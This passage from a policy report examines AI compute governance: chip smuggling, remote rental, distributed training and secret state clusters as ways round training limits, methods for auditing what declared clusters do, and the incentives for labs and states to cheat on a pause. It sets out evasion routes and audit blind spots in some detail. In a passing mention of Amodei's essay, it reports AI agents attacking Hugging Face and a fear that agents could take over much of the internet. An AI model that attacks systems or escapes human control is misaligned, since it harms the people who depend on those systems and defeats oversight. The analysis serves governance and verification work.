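| 240,000 | Banned chips in shipments that a former Megaspeed executive reportedly helped arrange | Two people who know her |
| Up to 1.5 million | All restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts | Trade statistics and private supply-chain data |

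The first figure may greatly overstate the number of smuggled chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The second figure may overlap with the first.

The largest estimate relies partly on a mismatch in customs data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers can explain that price.

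They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At eight chips per $400,000 server, that would be about 220,000 chips, so most of the 1.5 million must come from earlier years, other routes or data that SemiAnalysis hasn't published. The estimate is plausible, but outsiders can check only a small part of it.

Even the lower figures are large enough to matter for a safety rule. If 50,000 chips as fast as an H100 were in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. He estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China legally since the United States began allowing their sale there in December 2025.

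Smuggling chips costs more than buying them legally, and it leaves traces. Megaspeed paid about $34,000 per chip, so 29,000 chips would cost nearly $1 billion before the smugglers took their share. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have taken over 100 megawatts, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. Financing documents suggest that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, rents banned servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, though Moonshot disputes the documents. In most of these cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need, which a bank or supplier could have noticed.

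Public records can reveal buyers too. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traced restricted chips through Chinese government records, trade data and company ownership records, and found universities among the buyers. A finished model may also contain evidence of the chips used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of restricted chips in Chinese models. Such traces don't prove smuggling, since the developers could have rented the chips abroad. Examining models also would not expose a project that kept its models secret.

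### Rules on where chips are

The obvious way to counter smuggling is to check where each chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

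No American law requires such checks yet. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

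The act may be weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, and that "periodic" audits would be enough. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The department could also wait up to a year after the law passed before requiring anything. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports both criticisms.

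Location checks have other gaps. Most chips already in use can't run them, because the necessary firmware has to be there from the start. The act covers only exported chips, so it would not help with an undeclared cluster in the United States. A location check can also show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it.

### Renting through intermediaries

Renting chips costs less than smuggling them and was often legal. Megaspeed put servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to Grunewald, this was generally lawful as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The rent for a run of 10^26 FLOP is roughly a fifth of what Megaspeed would have paid for the chips.

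The US government restricted the practice on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau, says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also extends licence requirements to most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion.

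The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, so it is harder to avoid by splitting an order, although lawyers will probably argue about which sites count as linked.

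An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, covers chips that the United States allows companies to sell to China. Buyers must screen their customers for unauthorised remote access, and applicants must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

A supplier may break neither rule if it doesn't know who the real customer is. Checks on ownership and the source of the customer's money, like those Egan and Heim propose, would help. In Megaspeed's case, Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as security, and reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found only two employees. A safety regulator would need broader rules, because these depend on the customer's nationality. An American or European developer could rent the same chips for a prohibited run without triggering them.

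### Training spread over many sites

In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for several batches before the sites average their changes, so the links between sites can be much slower than those inside a data centre. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Companies have legitimate reasons to develop these methods, such as a shortage of power at any single site.

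The largest published run of this kind as of May 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion parameters, on volunteers' computers over the internet. The model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half of the limit in MIRI's treaty and a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 140 times as much. So nobody has publicly shown that the method works anywhere near the frontier, but this run was efficient, with the chips computing about 95% of the time despite the slow connections.

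Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates how much further the method could go. His central finding is that dispersed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold without using any site large enough to register, but that the cost climbs steeply with scale. The hardware would cost under $2 million at MIRI's limit and $3.8 billion at California's, a more than two-thousandfold increase for a hundred times the compute.

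The resulting model would also be worse than its FLOP count suggests, because small sites can't hold a large enough model. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are very uncertain, because the published experiments behind them used models with at most 16 billion parameters, trained in at most 16 copies, far below what he simulates. He also assumes that the evader has enough good training data and is willing to train for up to two years, though he thinks six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds.

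Rahman works at MIRI, whose own treaty is the strictest proposal he tests, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its weakness. He rates six possible remedies separately for states and for everyone else:

| Remedy | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
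| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry works well here because dispersed training wastes compute, so the evader needs more chips and has to keep more of them off the register. Rahman proposes a small change to MIRI's treaty, which would register clusters only by speed. He would also register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, because a site's memory determines how large a model it can hold. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

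Using more sites also means more people know about the project. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 18% for 20 people and 87% for 200. Rewards could raise the real figure. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. The Act would not cover prohibited training unless Congress extended it.

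### Secret state facilities

A government can keep its staff quiet much more easily than a company can, and its own regulator could hardly fine it. It may also make its own chips. Diverting about 3% of Huawei's expected 2026 output would provide enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Foreign sales records would not show the diversion, and inspectors would need access to the chip factories to notice it.

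Satellite imagery works best on the largest sites. A facility with 29,000 H100s needs around 30 megawatts, and one with the same computing power from Huawei's less efficient chips needs around 60. The working buildings at Horinger use about 170 megawatts. Analysts could estimate the number of chips there because they knew which campus to photograph, but a site a third of that size could pass for an ordinary data centre or a factory. A much larger secret project would be harder to hide. The AI Futures Project assumes that a covert project under Plan A might have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about half a gigawatt with efficient chips or a gigawatt with Huawei's. The project would have only a quarter of one per cent of the world's compute in that scenario, but it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a week.

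Past cases give some reason to expect that hidden training would be discovered. American, British and French leaders exposed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium. But proving that no other site exists is much harder than finding one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cites the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban as a warning. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, the Soviet Union offered three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

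Rahman cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear forces as a precedent for inspecting AI sites at short notice. Those inspections took place at sites the two countries had declared, which weakens the comparison. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of an undeclared site, but none did in its first 25 years. A right to inspect is most useful when intelligence agencies already suspect a particular building and their government is willing to start a dispute over it.

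China may not currently want a secret project to build superintelligence. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. But published policy is poor evidence about secret programmes, and a treaty that stopped everyone else would make cheating more rewarding.

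### Copied and stolen models

Stealing a finished model may cost less than any hidden training run, and compute controls do very little to stop it. The few dozen chips needed to run a copy would be hard to find even under MIRI's rules, and no law now in force requires their owners to register them. The theft may show up in the developer's network logs, but running the stolen model leaves few of the traces that a large cluster does.

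The developers' defences against theft of model parameters are doubtful. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, circulated in the Trump White House, which concluded that even the new American data centres are vulnerable. The main remedies are better security at the developer and limits on who can access the parameters. The November export rule added no remedy and formally removed the export classification for model parameters that the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework had created, although stealing parameters is still a crime.

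A threshold on training FLOP is also unlikely to catch a model distilled with little compute from another model's public answers. The original model's developer may notice a customer who sends an unusual number of questions and can cut off the account. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would catch some attempts to improve a stolen model if regulators could find the cluster.

### Small groups, companies and states

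Compute controls would probably stop a small group from secretly training a frontier model. Few groups could afford to rent enough chips, let alone spend billions on dispersed hardware, and those that could would have to explain the money to banks and suppliers. The controls would be less effective at 10^24 FLOP, where a run costs a hundredth as much as one of 10^26. Customer checks and a chip registry would make secret training at that scale harder, but some groups would evade them. A small group that wants a dangerous model could also more easily adapt one that somebody else has published or stolen.

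A large company can afford to hide a cluster, but it needs lenders, suppliers and hundreds of employees, any of whom might report it, and a court can seize its assets. In a country that enforces the rules, those risks would probably deter it from building a secret cluster of frontier size. The company would be more tempted to mislabel prohibited work in a data centre it had already declared, so regulators would also need to check what declared clusters are used for.

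States have the best chance of evading the controls. Chip tracking and export limits can make a state's secret project smaller and slower, and intelligence agencies may find it, but nobody can rule out such a project without inspections that the state accepts.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of controls can accept all this and still think the controls are worthwhile. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue that good verification avoids planning for the worst case. In the 1980s, American officials judged a treaty by whether they could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond, not by whether they could catch every violation.

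The delay from a higher cost is easy to estimate. If a control makes hidden training m times as expensive, and training becomes a times as efficient every year, an evader with a fixed budget has to wait

delay = ln m ÷ ln a

years. Rahman estimates that dispersal makes a run of 10^25 FLOP about three times as expensive. With threefold yearly gains in efficiency, that is a delay of one year, and with sixfold gains it is about seven months. If a treaty also slowed research, as he assumes MIRI's would, efficiency might improve by only 50% a year and the delay would be 2.7 years. His memory limit would add another year in that case, but only three to four months at today's faster rates.

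A year is useful if governments spend it finding the project or preparing for what it might build. Its value also depends on whether legal AI keeps improving. Under Plan A, the declared projects keep advancing, and a secret one with a two-hundredth of their research compute should stay well behind unless it steals their algorithms. Under the complete halt in MIRI's plan, legal AI stops improving, so a secret project that is three years behind will eventually overtake it. MIRI's plan therefore needs much better detection than Plan A does, for as long as the halt lasts.

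## Whether outsiders can check what a cluster is doing

Most AI chips are in data centres that their owners don't hide. But from outside, a cluster running a model for customers looks much like one training a prohibited model, and companies have good reasons not to let outsiders see their code. Workload verification means checking what the chips are doing without relying on what the owner says.

Lifland divides verification into two tasks. Auditors have to confirm that a company uses its declared compute as it claims, and that it has no compute they don't know about. Both are necessary, because auditors who can account for 90% of a company's chips still don't know what the other 10% are doing. Finding secret sites is mostly work for intelligence agencies and chip registries, while checking a known company for undeclared compute is closer to bookkeeping.

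### Methods for declared clusters

| Method | What it can establish | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How much compute the owner has | Number, type and location of chips | Usable now |
| Workload logs | What the owner says each chip did | Size and purpose of each job, sometimes its code | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| Repeating part of a computation | That a declared job produced the declared result | Code, data and model, unless a sealed facility does the work | Still in research |
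| Monitoring network traffic | Whether chips are working together as they do in training | Very little, if the device stores only volumes and fingerprints | Still in development |
| Reports signed by the hardware | Which software a chip ran and, eventually, how much arithmetic it did | Very little | Basic version on sale, the rest years away |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whether the company's account fits its internal data | Whatever the company lets them see | In use |

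An inventory is the simplest check. A company with a million H100-equivalents has 336 million chip-hours to account for every two weeks, and its records should list each one as part of a job or as idle time. Auditors can compare the inventory with invoices, rental contracts and electricity bills, and match serial numbers on site. If the company left out 29,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the records would be missing 9.7 million chip-hours, or 2.9% of the total. Auditors should be able to find a gap of that size from invoices, but they might not find it from electricity bills, because a chip's power use depends on what it is doing.

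*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates power monitoring "currently deployable" for rough checks, but nobody has published how often this method would misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

Workload logs also get the top rating when they consist of records that cloud companies already keep for billing. Software can use such data to guess what a job is. Classifiers trained on sources such as the records of an MIT supercomputer recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten neural network designs. Suppose a cloud company rents out clusters for inference only, and ten of its 1,000 jobs are secretly training. Software that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 inference jobs, few enough for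 inspectors to look into. However, researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work, and recognising that a job is training doesn't reveal whether an experiment is meant to improve safety or capabilities.

The owner writes the logs, so an inspector may want to repeat part of the work to check them. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, published the basic design for doing this in 2023. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the code, the order of the data and regular copies of the partly trained model. It gives the inspector a "hash" of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single parameter. Later the inspector picks some stretches of the run at random, repeats them from one saved copy to the next and compares the results with the saved copies.

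A run of 900,000 updates with a saved copy every 1,000 can be checked in 900 stretches. If the developer falsified a tenth of them, an inspector who repeated 45 at random would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. Repeating 45 stretches takes 5% of the run's compute, which would cost about $10 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP at October's rental price. If the developer falsified only one stretch, the chance of catching it would be 5%.

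Repeating a computation rarely gives identical results, because chips round their sums and the answer depends on the order of addition. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the chip adds from left to right and rounds each time. It gives 101 if the chip adds the two small numbers first. Thousands of chips produce many such differences. The inspector can accept small mismatches, or the developer can make the chips add in the same order every time, which may slow training.

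A transcript proves that one run took place but doesn't rule out other, secret runs. Shavit therefore also wanted the chips' firmware, the software built into them, to occasionally save a fingerprint of whatever model was in memory. Each fingerprint would have to match a declared run. If a company with a million chips secretly used 29,000 of them, checking 100 fingerprints from randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Today's chips don't do this in a way an inspector could trust.

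If an outsider checks a computation by repeating it, the developer's most valuable secrets are exposed to that outsider. The two sides could instead jointly build a small, isolated cluster that repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.

Network traffic can show whether chips are training together. In the 10^26 FLOP run described at the start, each copy of the model must exchange about 1.8 terabytes of corrections every ten seconds. A group of chips that writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers sends out only about 40 kilobytes a second. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because the traffic from chips that generate attempts resembles the traffic from chips that serve customers. But the chips generating attempts need new parameters whenever the developer updates the model, and a device on the cable could count these transfers.

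Such a device could also store fingerprints of the traffic, which inspectors would compare with those from a repeat of the same job. The owner wouldn't know in advance which cable or moment the inspectors would choose. But everything the company does passes through that cable, so the owner would also have to trust the device. The research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May to discuss ways of producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of another workshop, calls verification an "orphaned problem" that many influential people have noticed but not taken on.

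Recent AI chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer, and a server with such chips can already use their keys to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm that a genuine chip ran a particular program without seeing the customer's data, but the inspector still has to know what that program does.

Measuring how much arithmetic a chip has done is further off. An H100 has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware. One proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Another would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add up to at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion and need little space. Ansari cites an estimate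 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and that it would take another four years to reach enough chips. Ansari thinks the mechanism could be breakable as long as a break-in left traces that inspectors could find, as with the seals on nuclear material.

Evaluators can check things that no instrument measures. An evaluator based inside the company can ask a researcher what an experiment was for and compare the answer with the code. This method exposes the most company secrets, and its value depends on what the company lets the evaluator see and publish.

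### From log to published figure

A verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) combines an inventory, workload logs and an outside audit. In Dean and Larsen's design, the company starts with a database of all its jobs. Each entry gives the chip-hours, chip type and time. Research jobs also list their owner, code and datasets, and link to any AI agents that started them or were started by them. Jobs for customers list the account, model, number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the conversation. The company also keeps the text, unless it has promised the customer not to, in which case auditors have only the counts.

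One of Dean and Larsen's sample entries is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s. The company first converts this to H100-hours. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the job used 240,000 H100-hours, or 0.07% of what a company with a million H100-equivalents has in two weeks. AI and human reviewers then decide whether the job counts as capabilities work. This one probably would, because it ran a training program on a mix of web text.

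The company adds up all the entries and estimates its idle compute, such as spare chips, broken hardware and new racks that haven't started work. In Dean and Larsen's invented company, capabilities research uses 64% of the total before any cap. Another 2% goes to answering customers whose conversations the company later trains on, bringing capabilities work to 66%.

The company then publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method, gives the conversion ratios, lists discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimates the error. It also describes about 30 projects that the company has classed as not improving capabilities, picked at random and weighted by the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute really went on capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only a hundredth did, the chance would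 be 26% for one report but very close to 100% over a year of reports. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

A third-party auditor checks the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include it in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports, where a false statement can have serious legal consequences. They expect chief executives and boards who could be liable for the figures to check them much more carefully.

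Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This estimate comes from their analysis of how such an audit would work, not from a trial, so a company and an auditor would need to test it, preferably with a team paid to cheat.

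An error of 6% would be acceptable for some rules and far too large for others. Suppose a company can misreport 6% of all its compute. If it says it has cut capabilities work from 66% to 20%, the true figure could be as high as 26%, which is still a large cut. But if it has a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. An audit that works well for a cap on research compute could therefore miss a prohibited training run. Random fingerprints from the chips would suit a ban on large runs much better, once chips can provide them.

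### Anthropic's figures and its evaluators

Anthropic has tried two parts of such a system, published figures and outside evaluators. On 17 September 2026 it published estimates for eight days in July. Besides the 6% of research compute that went to safety work, it put AI-driven research at about 12%, according to EconoTimes. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company has a similar split, with 4 of the 68 percentage points it spends on research, or about 6%, going to work that doesn't improve capabilities.

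These figures would not be enough to enforce a cap. Both are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much of Anthropic's total compute was used to make models more capable. They also cover little more than a week. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It says it can't simply publish the evidence, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, including information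 about compute, is commercially sensitive.

METR had less access in its earlier reviews, but they were still useful. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither.

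For its next project, METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Karpf warned about this problem, which METR at least disclosed.

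METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team also disagreed, and that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to use the models. If so, METR mostly checked how Anthropic interpreted its data and had to trust that the data were accurate.

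The access gave the public a less reassuring picture than Anthropic's public report did on its own. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, it was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

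However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic argued that this material could help other developers move faster. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's office for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

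The argument for secrecy is reasonable for new algorithms but much weaker for compute allocation. A competitor would gain very little from learning that Anthropic spends 6% of its research compute on safety. It is therefore more worrying that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. The check would have been the closest thing to a compute audit in the project. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

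Such figures would be useful even without a cap. Verified totals for research compute over the past two years would do much to settle whether AI caused most of the acceleration, as METR thinks, or less than half, as Tadepalli does.

Some of METR's own people doubt that auditing is the right model for most safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. For instance, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Compute allocation seems a much better subject for an audit because chip-hours are easy to count, although it is hard to decide which of them were used for capabilities work.

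### Which rules depend on these checks

Lifland thinks that nearly every way of slowing AI development, short of switching chips off, depends on VCAD. Without it, he argues, a company could get around almost any rule by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody monitors.

To enforce a rule that AI models must wait several months before doing research inside the company that trained them, auditors would need to know which model each internal job used and whether a job was really for outside customers. They would also have to make sure that the company wasn't using a customer account, or another company's newer model, to do the same research. A rule that requires safeguards raises similar problems. If a company has to monitor all its AI agents, auditors need to know about every cluster where agents could run. Lifland says his overall confidence in these arguments is medium.

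The claim is clearly right about caps on research compute, but some other rules can be checked with less information. A limit on the number of chips a company may own requires only an inventory. A rule reserving a minimum share of compute for outside customers leaves evidence outside the company, because the customers know how many tokens they bought. An auditor could measure how many chip-hours a million tokens take and calculate the total chip-hours used for customers, without reading any research code. A cloud company can rule out runs above a certain size from the number of chips a customer rents and the length of the rental.

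That last check doesn't help with the leading developers, which could do a run of 10^26 FLOP on a small part of their clusters. Most pacing rules would cover these same companies, so Lifland's claim holds for most of the important cases. However, a disclosure need not be public for the rule to work, and Lifland himself says that verification matters more than publication.

### Clusters that belong to a state

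These methods assume that a company can be sued, fined or embarrassed, and that its staff might reveal what it is doing. A government that runs its own cluster controls the building, the staff and the software that would produce the evidence. Ansari's September survey covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they are running, 15 of which rely on technology in commercial use. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

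The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, gave five the same rating, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The finding concerns inference, so it doesn't show that repeating a training run or monitoring cables would fail. It still matters for training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference.

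Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are also the least developed. If chip companies began work on metering now, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034, three to five years after Plan A's 2029 agreement between the United States and China. Monitoring devices that attach to existing clusters could be ready sooner, since they wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

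Until such tools exist, governments could switch clusters off. Inspectors can use power meters, thermal cameras and seals on the server cabinets, all available today, to confirm that a data centre is idle without learning anything about anyone's models. At October's rental price, idling a million H100-equivalents would cost about $66 million a day, or $24 billion a year, and customers would lose services they depend on. Governments might accept that for a few weeks in an emergency. If they had to wait until the 2030s for chips with metering, most of the idle hardware would be obsolete.

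A milder option is to leave the chips on and replace the fast links between groups of them with slow ones. Inspectors can check this by looking at the cables and network equipment. If each group held a copy of a model with 0.9 trillion parameters and could exchange only one gigabit per second with the others, customers' text would need less than a thousandth of that capacity. But each exchange of training corrections would take four hours, so a training run of 900,000 updates would take about 400 years.

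Unfortunately, distributed training methods greatly reduce traffic. If the developer exchanged corrections only once every 100 batches and compressed them tenfold, communication would take about 14 seconds per batch. The run could then finish in about eight months, or somewhat longer because these methods waste some work. A link a hundred times slower would stretch the run to about 40 years. It could still carry customers' text, but it would be too slow for many services that produce images or video.

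## Whether companies and rival states would take part

Most ways of checking a cluster need the owner's cooperation or a government that can compel it. Companies and governments may want limits on their rivals' training but dislike limits on their own. So compute controls can slow AI development worldwide only if the strongest companies and governments accept them and comply.

### The cost of slowing down alone

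Suppose one AI company is six months ahead of its closest competitor and decides to work at half speed. The competitor catches up after a year. By then the leader has made only six months' progress, so the most advanced AI in the world is six months behind where it would have been. If the leader had stopped completely, the competitor would have caught up after six months, and the delay would have been the same. With a lead of L months, a company that slows to a fraction s of its normal pace stays ahead for

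L ÷ (1 − s)

months, and the delay it achieves in that time is always L. A company acting alone can't buy more time than its lead.

The competitor may also slow down, because it has less to copy. If it falls to a fraction f of its own normal pace, the delay becomes

L(1 − s) ÷ (f − s)

With s = 0.5 and f = 0.8, a six-month lead allows ten months of delay. Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to affect China in this way. But the former leader still ends up level with a rival that gave up nothing, and has probably lost customers.

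Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. He also describes a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead attributes this to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow.

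### When cheating pays

An agreement solves this problem only if its members expect each other to keep it. Suppose a party that secretly breaks a limit gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is p, the party can expect to gain

10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

from cheating. This is positive when p is below 25%, so the party complies only if the chance of detection exceeds 25%. For any gain G and penalty P, the break-even chance is G ÷ (G + P).

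Existing fines differ widely in how strongly they deter violations. A company that expects to make $100 million from a hidden training run if it isn't caught, and risks a European fine of $300 million if it is, breaks even at a 25% chance of detection. If it risks only California's $1 million fine, it breaks even at 99%. As Karpf wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. An evaluator inside an AI company can raise the chance of detection but doesn't add a penalty.

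Inspectors may get many chances to find a hidden project. If the project has to stay hidden for a year, a 2.4% chance of finding it each month adds up to a 25% chance over the year. Inspectors can also accuse someone wrongly. If a party that complies still has a 5% chance of being penalized, it loses 1.5 on average, and the chance of detection has to exceed 29% to deter cheating.

The example leaves out factors that could make cheating harder to deter. A government might believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others. If the gain from cheating is 1,000 instead of 10, the break-even chance rises to 97%, and other countries might be unable to punish a winner that powerful. They could also detect the cheating too late, after the cheater has finished training.

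A government also has more reason to cheat if it suspects its rival is cheating, even if it would prefer that both comply. But a secret project is dangerous for its owner too. A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would expect to lose from building it first, so it would need little policing. One that thinks the danger is small will be tempted to cheat. Agreement about the risk could therefore matter as much as good inspections.

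### Amodei's plan and what companies have promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive sets out a way to get from one company's promises to a worldwide agreement (Amodei, 2026). He says he became convinced in September that AI companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

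His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

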